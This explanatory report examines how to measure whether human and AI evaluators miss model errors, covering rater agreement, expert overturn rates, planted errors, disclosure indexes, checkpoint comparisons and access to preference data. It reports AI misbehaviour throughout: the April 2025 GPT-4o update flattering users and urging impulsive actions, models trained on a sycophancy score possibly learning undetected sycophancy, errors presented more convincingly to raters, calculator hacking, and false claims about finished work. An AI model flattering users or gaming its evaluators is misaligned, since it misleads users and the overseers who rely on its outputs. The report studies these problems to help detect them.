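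Low agreement between raters is ambiguous too. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described how OpenAI's contractors rate ChatGPT's responses to real users' prompts. Under one of their guides, responses should be helpful and accurate, but also clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Two raters could find the same factual error and still disagree about the overall rating because one prefers a warmer tone.

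A developer can investigate why raters disagree by changing the rating conditions. If clearer instructions raise agreement, the old ones were probably vague. If more time raises it, the questions were probably hard but checkable. If neither helps, the raters may differ in taste, or the question may be too hard for them. Asking about accuracy and style separately would also help, since people agree more readily about specific errors, as the CriticGPT study found.

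### Agreement in preference data

*TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data automatically, reports agreement rates for people and language models. Annotators saw a prompt and two responses, and chose the first, the second or a tie. On 300 randomly selected samples, people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. People agreed with language models about as often, though the rate was 90.33% in one comparison. Language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

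The paper interprets this as evidence that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. That is a reasonable conclusion about preferences, but it does not show that the preferred responses were correct. Language models often learn from similar data, so they may agree partly because they make the same mistakes. With 300 samples, a figure near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

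These figures describe a research dataset, not the preference data behind a production model. The 75% agreement OpenAI published for its GPT-5 factuality grader is a different measure because it compares human judgments of factual claims with the grader's.

If a developer published its raters' agreement, the figure might cover only part of the training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which people label some pairs of responses and language models label others. For each new pair, the software gives the models examples of similar pairs that people have already labelled. Several models then judge the new pair repeatedly, and the software combines the results. A person's mistake on one pair can therefore affect the labels of similar pairs.

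Combining verdicts makes labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If a model picks the correct response 60% of the time on each independent try, the majority of five tries will be correct about 68% of the time. But if a convincing error makes the model pick the wrong response 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time.

Some labels credited to human raters are produced by AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their rating work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit this and that it removes people it catches. Two raters who paste the same outputs into the same chatbot will usually agree, so this cheating can raise the agreement figure.

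Agreement is more useful for finding individual raters who aren't doing the job. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Suppose honest raters agree on 80% of two-way choices. Someone who chooses at random will agree with them about 50% of the time, and someone who always reverses their honest choice will agree only 20% of the time. Both should stand out after a few dozen shared items.

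The same check can penalise a careful rater who finds a bug that everyone else missed. Before dropping a rater for disagreeing with the majority, a developer should have an expert look at some of the disputed outputs.

### Overturn rates and planted errors

The expert overturn rate is the share of approved outputs that experts find to be wrong. In the example above, it is 22%. OpenAI's second review of "flawless" training data came close to measuring this rate, but another contractor did the review, not an expert.

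OpenAI already has suitable material for an audit. According to Cox, hundreds of contractors in Project Lily read real prompts, sometimes with whole conversations, and rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI could send experts a random sample of the responses these contractors approve.

An overall overturn rate can mislead, so developers should report the rate for each type of task. Suppose that half of the approved outputs answer simple requests, with an overturn rate of 2%, and half answer difficult ones, with a rate of 12%. The overall rate is 7%. In the next quarter the two rates rise to 3% and 15%, but simple requests now account for 80% of the approved outputs. The overall rate falls to 5.4%, even though the rate for each type of task has risen.

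A developer could also lower the rate by choosing lenient experts, giving them little time or counting only severe errors. Or it could tell raters to reject anything doubtful, which would make the approved outputs safer but discard many correct ones. Having experts re-grade a sample of rejected outputs would reveal this, and is needed anyway to calculate the false-positive rate.

Planted errors, described earlier as a test of the experts, are also a quicker way to check the raters. Once the errors exist, the developer can repeat the test every week without paying experts again.

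The result depends on which errors the developer plants. The original raters in the example would catch every planted error if all were obvious, while still missing two-thirds of the model's real errors. Raters may also learn to recognise errors the developer reuses. Contractors on OpenAI projects already post examples in shared Slack channels and ask each other for advice, Cox reported, so news of a planted item could spread quickly.

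The model's own mistakes on tasks with answer keys make a harder test for raters, as they do for the experts. The developer should replace these test items regularly. Because a rater who rejects everything would catch every planted error, the developer should also report how many correct outputs the raters reject.

### Time and expertise

Raters' working conditions make some missed errors predictable. If raters typically spend three minutes on a long contract, they cannot have checked it properly. The developer should therefore report how long raters spend per item, by task type and output length.

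For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and a union that organises workers at Google's parent company surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated completion time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In May 2023, a contractor for the data-labelling company Appen had already written to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Google's Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the technology news site Slashdot.

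A single long task can distort a rater's average time. A rater who finishes nine items in two minutes each and leaves a tenth open for an hour has an average of 7.8 minutes and a median of two. Raters may also spend recorded time on something other than checking. OpenAI's contractors treat very fast work as one sign that a colleague is using AI, so someone who does use it has a reason to leave items open longer. Even raters who make a real effort may miss errors. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people used their full three minutes on the reading questions and still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

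Raters need expertise as much as time. In the union survey, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. The lack of pay between tasks may discourage workers from turning down ones they don't understand.

The survey reports workers' impressions rather than measured error rates, and both organisations behind it campaign for better working conditions. It also covered other kinds of data work, such as rating search results. It gives good reasons to measure raters' time and expertise, but it cannot establish how many errors raters miss because they lack either.

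A developer could record whether each item falls within the rater's field and compare how often experts overturn approvals in the two groups. Suppose 40% of approvals come from raters working outside their field, and experts overturn 15% of those but only 5% of the rest. The overall overturn rate is then 9%. If the difference comes entirely from expertise, sending every item to a rater in the relevant field would cut the rate to 5%.

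Broad categories of expertise would make raters seem better matched to the items they check than they are. According to Slashdot, Google's "super raters" had to have a master's degree or a doctorate, but a doctorate in history does not help someone check a chemistry answer. Someone who knows chemistry should decide which items require knowledge of it. Raters should also be able to report that an item is beyond them without losing pay.

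### The same figures over successive rounds

To find out whether training is teaching the model to get errors past the raters, the developer has to repeat these measurements on the same requests after each round of training.

The table shows an invented case with three rounds of 1,000 outputs each. Raters approve 95% of correct outputs in every round, and the planted errors stay the same.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
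|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 250 | 220 |
| Wrong and approved | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Raters' approval rate | 79% | 84% | 88% |
| Expert overturn rate | 15.3% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Evaluator false-positive rate | 40% | 52% | 64% |
| Planted errors caught | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The false-positive rate has risen by 24 percentage points, even though the model makes fewer errors, raters like its outputs more and the overturn rate hardly changes. A developer that published only those other figures would seem to have a clear success. The raters still catch the same share of planted errors, so it is more likely that the model's errors have become harder for them to see than that they have become careless. If they also missed more planted errors than before, the developer should first check whether they were rushed or poorly trained.

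The number of missed errors rises from 120 to 140, so some requests that used to get a correct answer or an obvious error now get a convincing error. If training had only removed obvious errors, the false-positive rate would also rise, but the number of missed errors would stay the same or fall.

With 1,000 outputs per round, the rise from 120 to 140 could be random variation. By the sample-size formula given earlier, the developer would need about 4,400 outputs per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

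The developer could also spoil the comparison between rounds by rewriting the raters' instructions, hiring different raters or planting easier errors. Some changes are unavoidable, so the developer should publish the date of each one and, where possible, have both the old and the new raters judge some of the same outputs.

### What researchers have asked for and what developers disclose

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a list of details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors when they use RLHF for high-stakes applications. Several concern the raters:

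- how the company selected and trained them
- how it chose the examples they judged
- what type of feedback they gave, such as comparisons or scores
- what it did to ensure quality and consistency between raters

The list also covers the reward model, including how the company evaluated it and how it handled disagreement between raters. The handling of disagreement matters when most raters miss an error. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer the tidy but wrong median function and two notice the bug. A standard reward model that fits these choices will score the wrong function about 1.4 points higher than the alternative. The two careful raters reduce the gap, but nothing in the model identifies them as right.

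Casper and colleagues want companies to test the trained model for risky capabilities, including the ability to deceive a human. But their list doesn't specifically include how often raters approve wrong outputs. A company could satisfy the item on consistency by reporting the perfect kappa from the example above. An expert overturn rate and a detection rate for planted errors would fill that gap.

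The Transparency Index is a good guide to what companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers changed most of the questions and made some stricter. Seven of the 23 companies they contacted submitted reports, down from 14 a year earlier, and the researchers compiled reports on six others themselves.

Three of the 100 questions deal directly with people who produce training data. They ask for the main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions that workers receive, and workers' pay, location and protections. These belong to a group of 12 questions on how companies acquire data, which also covers web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data. Wan and colleagues report these scores for the group:

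| Company | Score on data acquisition |
|---|---|
| IBM | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% |
| Writer | 58% |
| Google, Meta | 33% |
| Anthropic | 25% |
| Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% |

OpenAI's score of 8% means it satisfied one of the 12 questions. IBM satisfied all 12, so full marks are possible, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

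The Index's questions on user feedback cover whether people can submit it and whether the company summarises the main categories. Such a summary could show that many users complain about false answers, but not how often users approve them. None of the 100 questions, as the Index defines them, covers inter-rater agreement, raters' error rates or time per item. A company could therefore get a perfect score without publishing any of the statistics described here.

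Other companies may hold some of those statistics. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinationals, says that AI companies rarely disclose whether they do data work in-house or through intermediaries, and cites a count of almost 500 companies that collect and label data. A supplier may hold the records of raters' time and qualifications, while the developer has the outputs and verdicts. Someone has to link the two sets of records to compare overturn rates for rushed and unhurried work, so developers would need to require suppliers to keep and share theirs.

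## Comparing models before and after a release

An auditor can find out whether training made missed errors more common only by comparing two models, and the result is less reliable the more the models differ in ways other than that training.

Anyone can compare successive public releases. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted models' sycophancy against their release dates. All the models were sycophantic, and the first few were moderately less so than later ones. Since 2024 there has been only a small upward trend, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Such a plot shows how the sycophancy of released models has changed but not why, because a new release usually differs from the last in its size, data, post-training and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

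Developers can also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new model over the same days. The two groups are alike on average, so a difference between them comes from the model they received. But if the developer changed five things in training, the test measures only their combined effect.

The third method uses checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers give the same prompts to a copy from just before preference training and a copy from just after. The two copies have the same earlier training, so any consistent difference between them comes from preference training.

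### What checkpoints of open models show

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) made this comparison with OLMo 3 7B, a small model with published checkpoints. Its rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model, and then stayed stable during the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) applied the same design to 13 checkpoints from five model families, with 81 versions of each question. One version was the plain question, and the rest named a right or a wrong answer in 40 ways.

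Preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 share a base model and differ only in their post-training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found about a tenfold drop in sycophantic agreement from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3. In the same tests, the DPO training that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B made sycophancy 3.6 times as common.

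Even a clean comparison of checkpoints may not reveal the effect of evaluators' mistakes. Most of OLMo 3's preference data involved no evaluator. The developers paired a response from a strong model with one from a weak model and labelled the strong model's response as better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search of these data that found very little sign of sycophancy. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs only slightly reduced the model's sycophancy. The most likely explanation comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers*, where the trained model's sycophancy depended on how sycophantic the strong model was relative to the weak one. A model can apparently learn sycophancy from the model that wrote the preferred responses, even if nobody preferred them for being sycophantic.

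The stage before DPO may matter too. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calculates that OLMo 3 was trained on about 17 times as many example responses to imitate as preference pairs. Imitation could have created the tendency that DPO then amplified, though it cannot explain the rise during DPO.

To isolate the effect of evaluators' mistakes, a developer would train the same checkpoint twice on the same pairs of outputs, once with the usual evaluators' verdicts and once with verdicts corrected by experts. Wen and colleagues ran a similar comparison by also training on true correctness. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the leading production models because developers keep both checkpoints and preference data private.

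### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

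OpenAI got little warning from its checks before release. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, also reports that OpenAI had tested several candidates on users. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

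OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to chat with each candidate, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts and released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

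The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

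The restored version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described as too sycophantic. Comparing the April version with it would therefore have measured only the latest increase in sycophancy.

The A/B test worked as an experiment, but it measured approval, which the new reward had helped train the model to get. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show how such a test can favour a less accurate assistant. They randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. But participants, who discussed policy questions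 or got feedback on emails, found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. Versions instructed to be agreeable got about the same approval scores as the ordinary model, with no significant increase.

OpenAI's explanation for the April failure is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward. Testing each change individually could not have isolated that effect, because the changes seem to have caused the failure in combination. OpenAI could test its explanation directly by retraining the whole update without that reward and comparing the two versions on the same prompts.

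Independent tests could not show how much sycophancy the April training added, and outsiders had only a few days to test that version. DarkBench, a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, came out in March 2025 and covered models from OpenAI and four other companies, as VentureBeat reported. After the rollback, researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford introduced ELEPHANT, a sycophancy benchmark, and found some sycophancy in every model they tested, according to VentureBeat. These results show that the problem went well beyond one update.

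### GPT-5 and the sycophancy score

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses to production-like conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. In OpenAI's early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users.

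These A/B tests are better evidence than the ones in April because they measured the behaviour itself, in a random sample of responses, not just whether users liked the model. The baseline was also the current GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. But OpenAI published only the relative change, and a 69% reduction could be a fall from 10% of responses to 3.1% or from 1% to 0.31%.

The larger difficulty is that OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. Such training can make a model less sycophantic, but it can also teach the model forms of sycophancy that the scorer doesn't recognise. For example, if 10% of an old model's responses are sycophantic and the scorer detects four-fifths of them, the measured rate is 8%. After training, the detectable kind might fall to 2% of responses while the undetected kind rises from 2% to 4% because it still pleases users. The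 measured rate would then have fallen by 75%, but the true rate by only 40%, from 10% to 6%.

OpenAI does not say whether the scorer used in training also produced the A/B figures. If it did, the figures show that the training carried over to real conversations, but they are weak evidence about any sycophancy the scorer misses. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a second measure, such as experts' verdicts, out of training. It should also avoid using that measure to choose between candidate models, since repeatedly picking the model that does best on a measure makes the measure less reliable, though less so than training on it.

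*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 from outside OpenAI. Research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT and graded its replies. Both models got the same 14 opening messages, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This measure covered sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice, weighted by strength. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn.

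This supports OpenAI's claim of a real improvement, because the graders had no part in training the model. It doesn't confirm how large the improvement was, since these were difficult conversations and the sample was small. Two graders' scores for individual behaviours also correlated only moderately, at 0.41, though the main results held whichever grader the team used.

A model with a lower sycophancy score can also be less responsive to trustworthy sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) measured how often models changed an answer when a user or a trustworthy source suggested a different one. Half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of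 the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. A before-and-after comparison should therefore also measure how often each model accepts corrections that it should accept.

### When better models make harder errors

Comparisons of evaluators' false-positive rates have a problem of their own. A more capable model makes fewer easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder to spot, even if training taught it nothing about persuasion. The worked example earlier, in which the rate rose from 60% to 80% between two models, could have come about in this way:

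| Per 1,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors (raters approve 30%) | 50 | 10 |
| Subtle errors (raters approve 90%) | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and approved | 60 | 48 |
| Evaluator false-positive rate | 60% | 80% |

The new model no longer makes 40 of the obvious errors and is otherwise unchanged. Raters catch each kind of error at the same rate as before, but the false-positive rate has risen by 20 percentage points.

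Experiments with language models as checkers show the same pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote answers with 15 that checked them. The checkers reliably recognised correct answers from any model, but they rejected far fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models. Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, that revealed the mistake. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in work by Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, than in work by the other two.

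Strong models have usually also had more post-training, so these comparisons can't separate ability from learned persuasiveness. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured how well an answer's justification helps a reader tell whether the answer is right. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to rank lowest, mainly because of their wrong answers. Post-training also tended to lower the score within model families. The result within families is more suggestive of an effect of training, but the readers were language models, and people might have judged differently.

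One remedy is to have experts sort each model's errors into types and then compare raters' approval within each type. In the table, raters approve 30% of obvious errors and 90% of subtle ones for both models, so this comparison correctly shows no change. If approval of obvious errors had risen from 30% to 50%, that would suggest that the new model presents its errors more convincingly. This method requires a larger sample because each type needs enough errors from both models, and the new model in the table makes only ten obvious errors per 1,000 outputs.

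The auditor has to be careful about matching answers on features that training may have changed, such as length. Errors in longer answers are harder to catch, and in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical answers, length explained roughly 35 to 43% of the gap between models in how easily checkers caught their errors. If preference training made the answers longer, and the length hides the errors, comparing only answers of equal length would remove part of the effect the auditor is looking for. Matching on how tangled the code is would cause the same problem in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

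The experts should therefore classify an error by its substance and ignore how well the output hides it. A median function that fails on lists of even length has the same bug whether its code is tidy or tangled. If raters approve code with this bug more often when it comes from the later checkpoint, the presentation is the likely reason. Wen and colleagues used a rougher control, keeping only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. This holds the question constant, but the model may make a different mistake after training.

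### Changes in users, prompts and system instructions

A model's measured behaviour can also change because people ask it different things, just as an overall overturn rate changes with the mix of tasks. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic analysis of requests for personal guidance, which found sycophancy in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These rates were unusually high among the topics it covered, so the overall rate would rise if a larger share of conversations were about either topic, even if the model stayed the same.

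Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's own data to compare how much weekly rates of misbehaviour varied within the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with how much they changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so the variation did not all come from users.

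For a typical behaviour, a developer can learn little about the effect of training by comparing the last week of one model with the first week of the next. It needs several weeks of data from each model to know how much the rate normally moves. Better still, it could keep a small random group of users on the old model for a month after the release, which would expose both models to the same news, holidays and school terms.

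Outsiders also face the problem that a model can change without a new name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with an earlier test from mid-August, run through OpenAI's interface for software developers. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, and about the reverse in October. GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, which makes a difference in the testing method a less likely explanation.

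GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the app. Most comparisons use only the API, which here would have made the gap between the models look about twice as large, or larger.

### Fixing the conditions in advance

Giving both models the same prompts removes most of these differences. Deployment simulation does this with recent private conversations, though the earlier turns still come from the old model and from people replying to it.

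Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people donated in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. For pairs of GPT-5-series models, the replay correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which one would misbehave less in production. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but old public prompts are still a poor substitute for current ones when the difference between models is small.

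The same graders should also score both models' outputs, preferably in one shuffled batch so that a panel cannot become stricter between the first model and the second. If a developer has improved its automated grader, it should run the new grader on the old outputs. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5 when OpenAI's graders changed. Outside groups that repeat a study, as the BBC and EBU hope to, could do the same with archived answers.

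Archived outputs may not answer an auditor's new questions. Nobody knew in 2024 that calculator hacking would be worth measuring, so checking whether an older model did it requires a working copy of that model. Developers should therefore keep each released version, its system prompt and the checkpoint from before preference training in working order. A model's name doesn't identify the exact version tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 comparisons used the latest versions of live models such as o3, so the results for those models may differ slightly from the ones OpenAI published at launch.

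Finally, the developer can publicly register its forecast, measure and method of analysis before the release. This prevents it from choosing whichever comparison turns out best, and makes later corrections visible. In their GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues corrected several mistakes, including the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, which they had entered as 74 per 100,000 outputs instead of 267.7. That mistake had favoured their method, and they published the results before and after the correction.

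A registered forecast could also specify what would stop a release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches if proxy measurements or testers' judgement indicated problems such as deception or unreliability, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", but it did not give a threshold. A developer could commit, for example, to delaying any model if evaluators approve five percentage points more of its wrong answers than of the previous model's, after matching for the type of error. Recording the threshold in advance would make it harder for the developer to dismiss an unwelcome result because users liked the model.

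## Giving researchers access to preference data and conversation logs

Comparing checkpoints can show that preference training made missed errors more common, but researchers need the preference data to find out why. They also need conversation logs to re-grade production outputs. The leading developers keep nearly all of both private.

### What a preference record contains

The simplest preference record has a prompt, two outputs and a choice. The helpfulness data that Anthropic released in 2022 consist of pairs of conversations, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". That is enough to train a reward model, but a study of evaluators' mistakes needs more:

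| Field | What researchers need it for |
|---|---|
| Prompt, earlier messages and any files | Experts cannot judge a summary of a contract without the contract |
| All candidate outputs | Shows whether a rater who chose a wrong output had a correct one to choose |
| Choice, including ties | Shows what the evaluator rewarded |
| Source of the choice | Separates people's verdicts from those of language models |
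| Rater code (a number in place of a name) | Separates a general tendency from the habits of a few raters |
| Time spent | Shows whether rushed raters miss more errors |
| Instructions and tools | Shows what the raters had to look for and could check |
| Model version and date | Allows comparisons between rounds of training |
| Use in training | A mistaken choice that the developer threw out cannot have taught the model anything |

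Researchers also need rater codes to estimate the uncertainty in their results. Suppose 20 raters give 50 verdicts each. If two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the standard correction divides the 1,000 verdicts by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, so they are about as informative as 290 verdicts from separate people. Without the codes, researchers would treat all 1,000 as independent and be far too confident in the result.

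### Finding out what wins a rater's choice

Experts first re-grade a random sample of the outputs that raters chose, which gives the share that are wrong. To find out what made the wrong ones attractive, the experts also have to re-grade the outputs that raters rejected. Researchers then keep the pairs with one right and one wrong output, and test whether a feature unrelated to correctness, such as length or the number of citations, predicts when raters choose the wrong one.

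Suppose raters choose the wrong output in 20% of these pairs when the right one has more citations, and in 45% when the wrong one does. Detecting that difference would take about 52 pairs of each kind, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If 10% of outputs are wrong, and errors in the two outputs are independent, 18% of pairs have exactly one wrong output. The experts would therefore have to re-grade about 580 pairs, or 1,160 outputs, which would cost about $87,000 at $75 per output. The real number would probably be higher, because both outputs are often wrong when the question is hard.

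With more data, researchers can estimate the effects of several features at once by treating an output's score in the Bradley–Terry model as the sum of each feature's contribution. If correctness adds 1 to the score, raters pick a correct output over an otherwise similar incorrect one 73% of the time. If more citations add 1.5, raters pick an incorrect output with more citations over a correct one with fewer 62% of the time.

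Such a result would not prove that citations caused the choices, since outputs with many citations may also be better organised. Researchers can test whether they did by adding irrelevant citations to a copy of an output and showing the two versions to different raters.

### What public preference data have shown

Sharma, Tong and colleagues did an early analysis of this kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of outputs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label how each pair differed, for instance in truthfulness or agreement with the user's views. A statistical model using only these labels predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest predictors, although raters also favoured truthful outputs.

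The team then tested the reward model for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with a helpful explanation, the model still scored the sycophantic answer higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The raters who produced Anthropic's data had chatted with the model themselves, so they could reward it for agreeing with their own opinions. The result may not apply to raters who judge other people's conversations. Claude 2 is also several generations old.

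*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers newer systems. It contains more than 24,000 conversations in which volunteers compared two chatbots that could search the web, along with about 12,000 votes. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. These votes suggest that readers often reward answers with sourcing problems, which were common in the BBC/EBU study.

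Surge AI, which sells data labelled by skilled raters, re-graded 500 votes from Chatbot Arena's leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them, and strongly with 39%. Surge has a commercial interest in this result because developers who distrust free votes may pay for expert ratings. The 52% figure is also suspiciously high. If there were no ties, random votes would produce about 50% disagreement, so either the voters did no better than chance by Surge's standards or the 500 votes were unrepresentative. An independent group would have to repeat the exercise on a random sample, with graders who didn't know how people had voted, before anyone could rely on the result.

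Volunteers' votes can't replace paid raters' labels. Volunteers write their own prompts, follow no instructions, and can vote after reading two lines. Unlike paid raters, they don't risk losing a job if they are careless. But they know what they wanted to find out, which a paid rater often has to guess. Their votes are closer to the thumbs-up ratings that ChatGPT's users give, so researchers can learn more from re-graded public votes about training on user feedback than about training on raters' judgements.

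### Old public conversations in place of private logs

WildChat contains about a million donated ChatGPT conversations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original answers, so re-grading those would measure only obsolete models. OpenAI's researchers instead replayed the conversations with newer models.

Williams and colleagues compared the resulting rates of misbehaviour with those in production for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Estimates from WildChat were off by a mean factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. If a behaviour occurred 10 times per 100,000 outputs, an average error would put the estimate at about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 18 or 6 with OpenAI's conversations. The 63.9% accuracy in ranking two models, mentioned earlier, came from the same replay.

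*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a fuller test that added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. Across 19 behaviours, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, so WildChat could still separate common problems from rare ones. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its production rate, even though they were written before that model existed.

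Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for the behaviours that matter most for misleading evaluators. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six that they associate with long tasks and tool use, including fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, and false claims about tools or finished work. These are six of the seven kinds of misrepresentation in the GPT-5.4 table above. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with the modest averages, most likely because it uses raw ratios, which become very large when a behaviour hardly ever appears in one of the two sets of conversations.

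Part of the weakness comes from the prompts, many of which give a model little opportunity to misreport its work. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders also can't see a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the mean error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can't detect the model's uncertainty.

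The method also works for companies that share no data. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, an automated test from Anthropic that uses invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a grader from another company would have been a better check.

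These estimates all depend on automated graders, and none includes a verdict from the usual evaluator. An outside group could run the two-panel audit described earlier on the new answers without the developer's permission, but the result would apply to the WildChat prompts, not to current use.

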